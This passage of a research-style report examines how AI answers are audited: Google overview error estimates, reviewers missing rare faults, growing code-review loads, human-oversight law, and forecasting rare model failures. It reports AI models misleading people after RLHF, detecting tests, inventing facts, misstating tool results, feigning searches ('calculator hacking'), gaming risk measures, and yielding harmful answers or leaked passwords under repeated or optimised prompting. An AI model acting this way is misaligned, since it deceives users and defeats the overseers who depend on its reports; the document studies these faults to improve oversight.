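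Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported in its February round, three times as many. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, but Oumi's model saw only the passages that an overview pointed to, while Grok could search whole pages. An auditor can substantially raise or lower the rate of unsupported claims just by deciding how much of each page counts as the source.

Comparing a claim with its source also can't establish whether the claim is true. According to Reid, the overview about eating rocks followed its source faithfully, so Grok would probably have marked the overview's claims as clear.

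Many queries trended on more than one day, so Xu and colleagues also tested how stable the overviews were. When a query produced an overview two appearances in a row, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. The news had sometimes changed in between, and a reworded overview may contain the same facts. But according to the Times report in the Miami Herald, Google may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query even seconds apart, which would make it unreliable to apply a verdict on one answer to the next.

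### How many errors an hour?

The Times concluded from Oumi's results that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation assumes that every Google search produces an overview, and Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If 9% of those overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour.

Estimates of how often overviews appear vary widely. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of about a thousand Americans through a browser extension in January and February 2026, and overviews came up on about 42% of them. An earlier analysis by the Pew Research Center, based on the browsing of 900 American adults, found overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI summaries are ending search sessions, reducing click-through behavior*.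 The last column of this table is arithmetic, not a measurement:

| Searches behind the rate | Share with an overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong overviews an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (assumes an overview on every search) | 100% | 570 million | 51 million |
| Desktop searches, early 2026 (Agarwal and Sen) | 42% | 240 million | 22 million |
| Searches by 900 adults, March 2025 (Pew Research Center) | 18% | 103 million | 9 million |
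| Trending searches, spring 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of 600 million errors a day, or 25 million an hour. This implies that roughly half of all searches show an overview.

None of these rates can represent all of Google's traffic. Half of the trending searches were about sport, where overviews are fairly uncommon. Agarwal and Sen recruited people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, so they have no data on phones. All three studies were American, and Pew's figure is a year older than the others.

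The 9% error rate is just as doubtful, since it comes from hard trivia questions. Multiplying it by the number of overviews gives the right total only if ordinary overviews are wrong as often as those in Oumi's test, which no one has shown. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches and 99% of them were accurate, Google would still show about 800,000 wrong ones an hour because it handles so many searches.

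The total also depends on the unit counted. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had an average of 1.4 unsupported claims each. At 78 million overviews an hour, a newspaper could use the lowest rate in the table and still report about 110 million unsupported claims an hour.

### Searches that both audits left out

Oumi used SimpleQA questions, which OpenAI had chosen to be hard, and Xu and colleagues used searches that were popular at the time. Neither team took a random sample of rare searches. Few people may ever type a SimpleQA question into Google, but these questions don't represent rare searches in general because each had to have a single answer that could be checked. That rules out requests for advice, such as how to keep cheese on a pizza.

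Trending searches include new queries prompted by news events but leave out one-off queries from individuals. Reid used Google Trends to show that practically no one had asked about eating rocks. Xu and colleagues took their queries from the same tool, so their method would have picked up the question only after it became famous. They acknowledge that their sample may not reflect rare searches. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews, all on trending health topics, and may not hold for someone searching an unusual combination of symptoms.

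A random sample of real searches would include rare queries in their proper proportion, but drawing one requires Google's query log, which outsiders don't have. Google also blocks automated searches, so both teams had to disguise their software as a person using an ordinary browser. Even a random sample of 7,583 overviews, the number Xu and colleagues collected, would be too small to confirm Google's claim of fewer than one policy violation in 7 million queries. If the sample contained no violations, the auditors could rule out only rates above about one in 2,500.

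A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's is probably the best substitute for the log. It recorded whatever people searched for over two weeks, including one-off queries. Agarwal and Sen were studying clicks and did not grade the overviews, but another team could save the text of each overview and have people check a random sample. But the volunteers would know that the extension was recording their searches, and might use another device for embarrassing or medical ones.

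## Experiments on how well people catch rare errors

How much even a random sample of AI answers reveals depends on how well reviewers notice the faults in it. If most answers are good, a reviewer may go for hours without seeing a serious fault, and psychologists have found that people often miss things they rarely see. They call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain what people are looking for.

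### Rare targets in pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a noisy background, a task similar to screening airport baggage. Twelve people each searched 2,000 displays, 1% of which contained a tool. They missed 30% of the tools, compared with 7% when half the displays contained one. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people were giving up too early. After many correct "no tool" answers in a row, they sped up until they were stopping sooner than it usually takes to find a tool.

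Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key:

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
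| 1% (Wolfe and colleagues) or 2% (Fleck and Mitroff) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed the "no tool" key out of habit. Habit explains only part of the effect, because in later experiments, letting people correct their answers reduced the extra misses for rare targets but didn't eliminate them, even when people also had to slow down.

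Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that rarity explains why radiologists miss cancers. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in the experiment took less than three seconds per display. An earlier study of radiologists had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions either, even among novices, although its task may have been too easy to show one.

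In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. With only 50 cancers, the 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the cancers were the same both times, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap.

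*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest summary of this research, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separately measures how well people can tell targets from other items and how much evidence they want before reporting one. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to recognize targets, but it made them much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average.

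Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean a reviewer's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In an audit, the term means the share of faulty answers she marks, which can fall steeply even if that ability hasn't changed.

The average of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because they lacked the necessary data. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

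*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* studies much rarer targets, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the rate was 92%. Some of the gap could be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

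The game's results suggest that the frequency of each kind of fault matters to an auditor, as well as the overall failure rate. A reviewer who finds something wrong with one answer in 20 sees errors often enough to stay alert, but she may still miss a dangerous dose of medicine if she has never seen a chatbot recommend one.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

Researchers have tried many remedies for missed rare targets, with modest success. Wolfe and others tested seven, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only one improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

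Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people better at finding rare targets, though prevalence mattered more than the reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivating people and from telling them they had missed targets that were never there. If a company gave its reviewers such false feedback, they might doubt its genuine corrections.

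Warnings and breaks look less promising. Fleck and Mitroff told people that tools would be rare and to resist answering "no tool" automatically, and prompted them to take a break after every 200 displays. People who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Attention may drift despite these measures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, a different explanation from habit or early quitting.

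Asking several people to judge each item usually helps, but how much it helps depends on how an auditor combines their verdicts. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups generally missed fewer targets than individuals did. The exception was a condition with 10% prevalence in which individuals missed more than half of the targets, so adding judgments did not reduce the group's misses.

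Suppose three reviewers judge each answer independently and the majority decides. If each misses 40% of faults, the majority misses about 35%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. An auditor looking for rare faults would catch more by rechecking every answer that any of the three marked as faulty. If each reviewer misses 60% of faults, all three miss a given fault only about 22% of the time, though the gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same ones.

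Planted errors seem more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers miss than for helping them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases in breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. But the planted cases in the hospital study showed how many cancers radiologists were missing in ordinary work.

An auditor who wants to measure her reviewers' sensitivity, the share of faults they catch, should likewise scatter planted faults through ordinary answers. If she tests reviewers on a batch in which half the answers are faulty, she may measure a sensitivity of 88% when it is 70% in ordinary work. Her upper bound on the failure rate would then be too low. Scattering 100 planted faults through a sample of 10,000 answers adds only about half a day's reading for one person. But it also raises the prevalence of faults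 to at least 1%, so her reviewers' sensitivity may still be lower than she measured when a fault is much rarer.

### From pictures to text

The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, so none involved reading an argument or checking a fact. Experiments on text often avoid making targets rare, because participants would have to read much more to encounter enough of them. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, for example, studied how well people recognise phishing emails, which try to trick them into giving away passwords or money. Half of its emails were phishing, which the paper acknowledges is far more than most people receive.

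Reviewers of AI answers probably also become reluctant to report faults when they rarely see any, since this happened with many kinds of picture. They must decide when to stop looking too, and a reviewer who has checked 50 sound citations has little incentive to check the next one. But the miss rate for AI answers can't be inferred directly from the miss rate for tools, because finding a fault in an answer is a different task from finding a hammer among toys. Anyone who looks at the hammer can see what it is, while a reviewer may have to look up a date to know that it is wrong.

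The effect may also be weaker for reviewers than in laboratory studies that give constant feedback, because reviewers seldom learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target when they were told after every trial whether they had been right. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback.

Without feedback, people may even begin to see more of what they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when examples of a category became rare, people widened the category to include milder cases. In one task, which used text, people judged research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals they had previously considered acceptable.

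A company that tracks its failure rate over time can miss an improvement if its reviewers become stricter. Suppose a new model gives half as many rude answers as the old one, but reviewers gradually begin to count curt answers as rude. The company may see no improvement. Mixing some of last year's answers into this year's sample would reveal the change, because reviewers would now mark answers they had passed before.

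### How people judge AI answers

People often disagree when they judge AI answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked trained workers to compare a model's answers to the same prompt. The workers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement surely reflected reasonable differences in taste.

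High agreement between reviewers can also mean little when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 answers and each mark 100 at random. They will agree on about 98% because both leave nearly all the answers unmarked, but they will typically have only one marked answer in common. An audit report should therefore state how often a second reviewer confirmed the first one's marks. Two reviewers can also agree because the same persuasive answer misled them both.

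The way companies train models may make their answers more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After this kind of training, the answers convinced more people but were not correct more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The participants were short of time, as most reviewers are, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with more of it.

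Reviewers who can see a machine's verdict are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because it came from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

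### When output grows faster than review

These experiments give reviewers a fixed number of items, but at work the number can grow faster than the staff. Programmers at software companies usually submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI.

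The 564 developers who were active for at least three months went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate by He and colleagues of the effect of using AI is smaller, at about 1.5 times, because output was also rising across the whole company. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

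| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds because there were so many more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow careful reading or a quick glance, and the records don't show which.

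Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if many of the new changes had broken the product, somebody would have had to undo them.

A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching faults. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Developers also repair many faults instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they couldn't check whether the fix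 was to the same code.

Many human reviews may also never have caught much, in which case the company could skip them without affecting reverts. To distinguish between these explanations, it could plant known faults in some pull requests and count how many of the faults reviewers catch.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality once reviewers or automated systems approve changes more readily.

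Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. But an analysis of review conversations leaves out code that nobody reviewed, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

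Code is a favourable case for human review because programmers can run automated tests and undo a faulty change if they find it later. A chatbot company can fix its model, but it can't undo an answer that a user has already acted on.

### Assistance for reviewers

One response to the shortage of reviewers is to give them an AI assistant that points out possible faults for them to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a model called CriticGPT to critique code from ChatGPT. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers.

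But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. So in that experiment, CriticGPT mainly helped people find more bugs, while they mainly filtered out its false alarms. This arrangement works well for code because a programmer can often test whether a reported bug is real. A reviewer may find it harder to dismiss a false objection to a medical answer.

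The form of assistance seems to matter a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people fact-checking AI output. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging whether to trust it. A company could apply this by giving reviewers the relevant source passage and hiding the model's verdict until they have recorded their own.

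An assistant can also change where people look. If it highlights three doubtful sentences in a long answer, the reviewer will probably check those more carefully and the rest less. This helps if the assistant misses few faults, but the reviewer's sensitivity then depends on the assistant's. An auditor would need to test the reviewer and assistant together, using planted faults that include some the assistant fails to highlight.

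### Laws that rely on reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

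Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context of use, but it does not require a person to read every output. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The high-risk rules mostly do not cover ordinary conversations with a general chatbot.

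The EU has postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

A warning about automation bias in a training course is a weak safeguard on its own. Fleck and Mitroff warned people about rare targets, and the people they warned still missed nearly a third of them. Their experiment tested the effect of rarity, not trust in machines, so it does not prove that warnings about automation bias fail. But the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study presumably knew that software makes mistakes, yet its wrong suggestions still misled them.

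In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors.

Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned human oversight works. For a system with few errors, a short trial on a balanced set of cases would not be enough, because reviewers may do much better on such a set than in ordinary work. The agency would need a trial like the one in the breast screening service, which took nine months to insert 100 cases.

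## Forecasting and replay tests: from small samples to full traffic

Even a reviewer who never missed a fault would see only the faults in her sample. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to predict how a model will behave on far more queries than they can test. Anthropic's researchers extrapolate from near misses in a small test, while OpenAI's have a new model redo the answers in old conversations before its release.

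### Near misses

If 1,000 test queries produce 1,000 acceptable answers, the rule of three still allows for failures on up to 0.3% of queries. A chatbot's wording is also partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Some of the 1,000 queries may have had some chance of producing a bad answer, which a pass or fail result doesn't record.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1%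 to 27.1%.

A program judged these answers, and with 10,000 answers to each request, even a very low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag many requests. But the share for another model, Olmo-3-7B, was only 17.9%, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make forecasts from near misses. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, for instance by sampling 100 answers and counting the bad ones. They call p the query's elicitation probability. A large deployment will probably include queries with a higher p than any in the test, so they try to predict how high p will go.

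They first convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A p of one in a million gives a score of about −2.6, one in 100 gives −1.5, and one in two gives 0.4. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line extended through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

They then rank the queries by score. Statisticians call the share of queries that score above a given value the survival function, S. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about one in 1,000 at the highest score, two in 1,000 at the second highest, and so on. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S follows a straight line at the top end:

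log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Its slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

and because log(1/n) equals −log n,

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The paper's last formula has log n − b in the brackets, but the minus sign appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method and gives the formula with a plus sign.

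Suppose the slope is −2 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has a p of one in a million, which is a score of −2.63. A deployment of 100,000 queries is 100 times larger, so log n rises by 4.61 and the score rises by half of that, to −0.32. Converting back gives a p of 0.25. In the test, no query came anywhere near a likely failure, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a bad answer about one time in four. (With the printed sign, the formula would give the worst of the original 1,000 queries a p above 99.9%.)

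The forecast depends heavily on the slope. Each row here starts from the same test result, a p of one in a million for the worst of 1,000 queries:

| Slope | Worst of 10,000 queries | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 5% | 53% | 87% |
| −2 | 1.3% | 25% | 65% |
| −3 | 0.2% | 5% | 25% |
| −4 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 9% |

Ten points are not many for estimating a slope, and a different random set of 1,000 test queries could easily move the forecast from one row to the next.

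### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information that a chatbot should refuse to give. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers. This takes much less compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

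The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The average error of the forecasts fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten.

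A factor of 50 matters less when both numbers are tiny, and the average gap between the forecast and the real probability never exceeded 0.02. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimates are safer, but a company that relied on these forecasts would still be falsely reassured about a third of the time.

The results were better in a smaller experiment that did sample answers, 100 or 500 for each query. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 in probability, and their predictions of when the highest p would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. In another test, the unwanted behaviour was choosing a misaligned option in a multiple-choice question, such as one that would give the model more power. When no test case had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.14.

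Many low-risk queries can together make a bad answer likely. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All of these results depend on the assumption that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries to the model or start using it for new things. They also tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT received in a day in June 2025 would span more than six. They expect the method to work at that scale,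 but nobody seems to have checked.

### An outside test

Schwarzer and Niekum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 63 times the forecast based on 250 others.

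Another experiment, in which a model had to keep a password secret, explains part of the problem. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised and much better at extracting the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Without them, the line fitted to the test scores reflected only the ordinary prompts. When the test set came only from the mildest group of prompts, the squared error of the forecast was more than four times larger still.

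So a new query does not make the forecast wrong if the test included queries of the same kind. But if the test missed a rare kind of query, the forecast is too low, and no one can tell this from the test results.

Chance has the opposite effect. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points, the fitted line tends to be too steep, which raises the forecast, even when the true tail is perfectly straight. That may be why only about a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

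Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures lie on the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60, and also made the worst failures less likely. However, training a model against a risk measure can lower the measured risk without making the model safer. For example, a measure that covers only the first word of a reply would miss a password in the second sentence. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies for such leaks and found none, but they recommend that anyone who trains a model this way run the same check.

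### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasts from near misses need an accurate p for each query, and sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling. They make a deliberately less safe copy of the model, sample its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling from the original. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more precise estimates of this kind as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. An auditor can also use importance sampling to choose answers for review.

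Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is another reason not to apply a verdict on one query to a similar one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates small probabilities in stages. Suppose a tester runs a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% with the worst results, generates new prompts close to those, and keeps the worst 10% again. After six rounds, the remaining prompts represent one in a million of the original distribution, because 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how likely models were to produce extremely long answers.

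Their prompts, however, are randomly generated strings of word fragments, not user queries. They say the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete the rest of the conversation after each one, and have the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then grades each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

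The forecast for the new model is the share of replayed answers that show a given fault. After release, the same graders check a sample of the model's real answers, and the team compares the two rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from tests that researchers had written or assembled.

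The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the method and filed final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so these forecasts were still blind. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

A company often mainly needs to know whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's older test for this uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories covered by both this test and the replay test, the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next 13 times. The replay test predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the older test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test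 predicted no change.

The 92% slightly overstates the replay test's accuracy in practice, because a company can't know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the replay test was right 20 times and the older test 16 times.

The replay test also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some faults are always far more common than others, so a forecast can be several times too high or too low and still correlate well. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 answers. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay test, and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

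Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay test would beat this simple assumption, but their results did not support the prediction. The replay test was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

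It did better than rate estimates from the older prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results.

A company that already measures its current model carefully therefore has a forecast that is hard to beat, at least when the next model is similar. The replay test is more useful as a warning that a particular fault is about to become much more or less common. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show it working well and others show it failing:

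| Fault (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. For a service with 2.6 billion answers a day, the forecast rate would mean about 44,000 cases a day and the actual rate about 915,000.

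To find the cause of their forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The queries and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. They concluded that the replay was the main source of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. They suspect that the software they used to generate the answers differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. Measuring how much the fix has helped will require another round of blind forecasts.

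### Changes in what people ask

The GPT-5.4 replay used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, and the real answers for comparison came from 12 to 26 March. Few of the March messages can have repeated the earlier ones word for word, but the replay test needs only a similar mix of situations in the two periods, not matching queries.

To measure how much the mix had changed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the winter conversations and on its own conversations from March, with the same software each time. The rates for the 20 categories differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This may be the best available evidence that a test on old queries can stay informative when most queries are new. But it covers only a few weeks, one company and faults the team already knew about.

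For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, rather than from users. An auditor who compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for progress. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

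Slow changes in the mix of queries are easier to handle than sudden ones. If a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, people will ask for things that rarely appear in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about that situation.

### Faults that a replay misses

Williams and colleagues write that the replay test largely turns coverage into "a sample-size problem" and "an auditing problem". With enough conversations, each kind of fault will eventually appear, and a person or an automated check then has to recognise it. This is a fair description if the replay is faithful and users keep asking for the same sorts of things. But a larger sample would not have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking.

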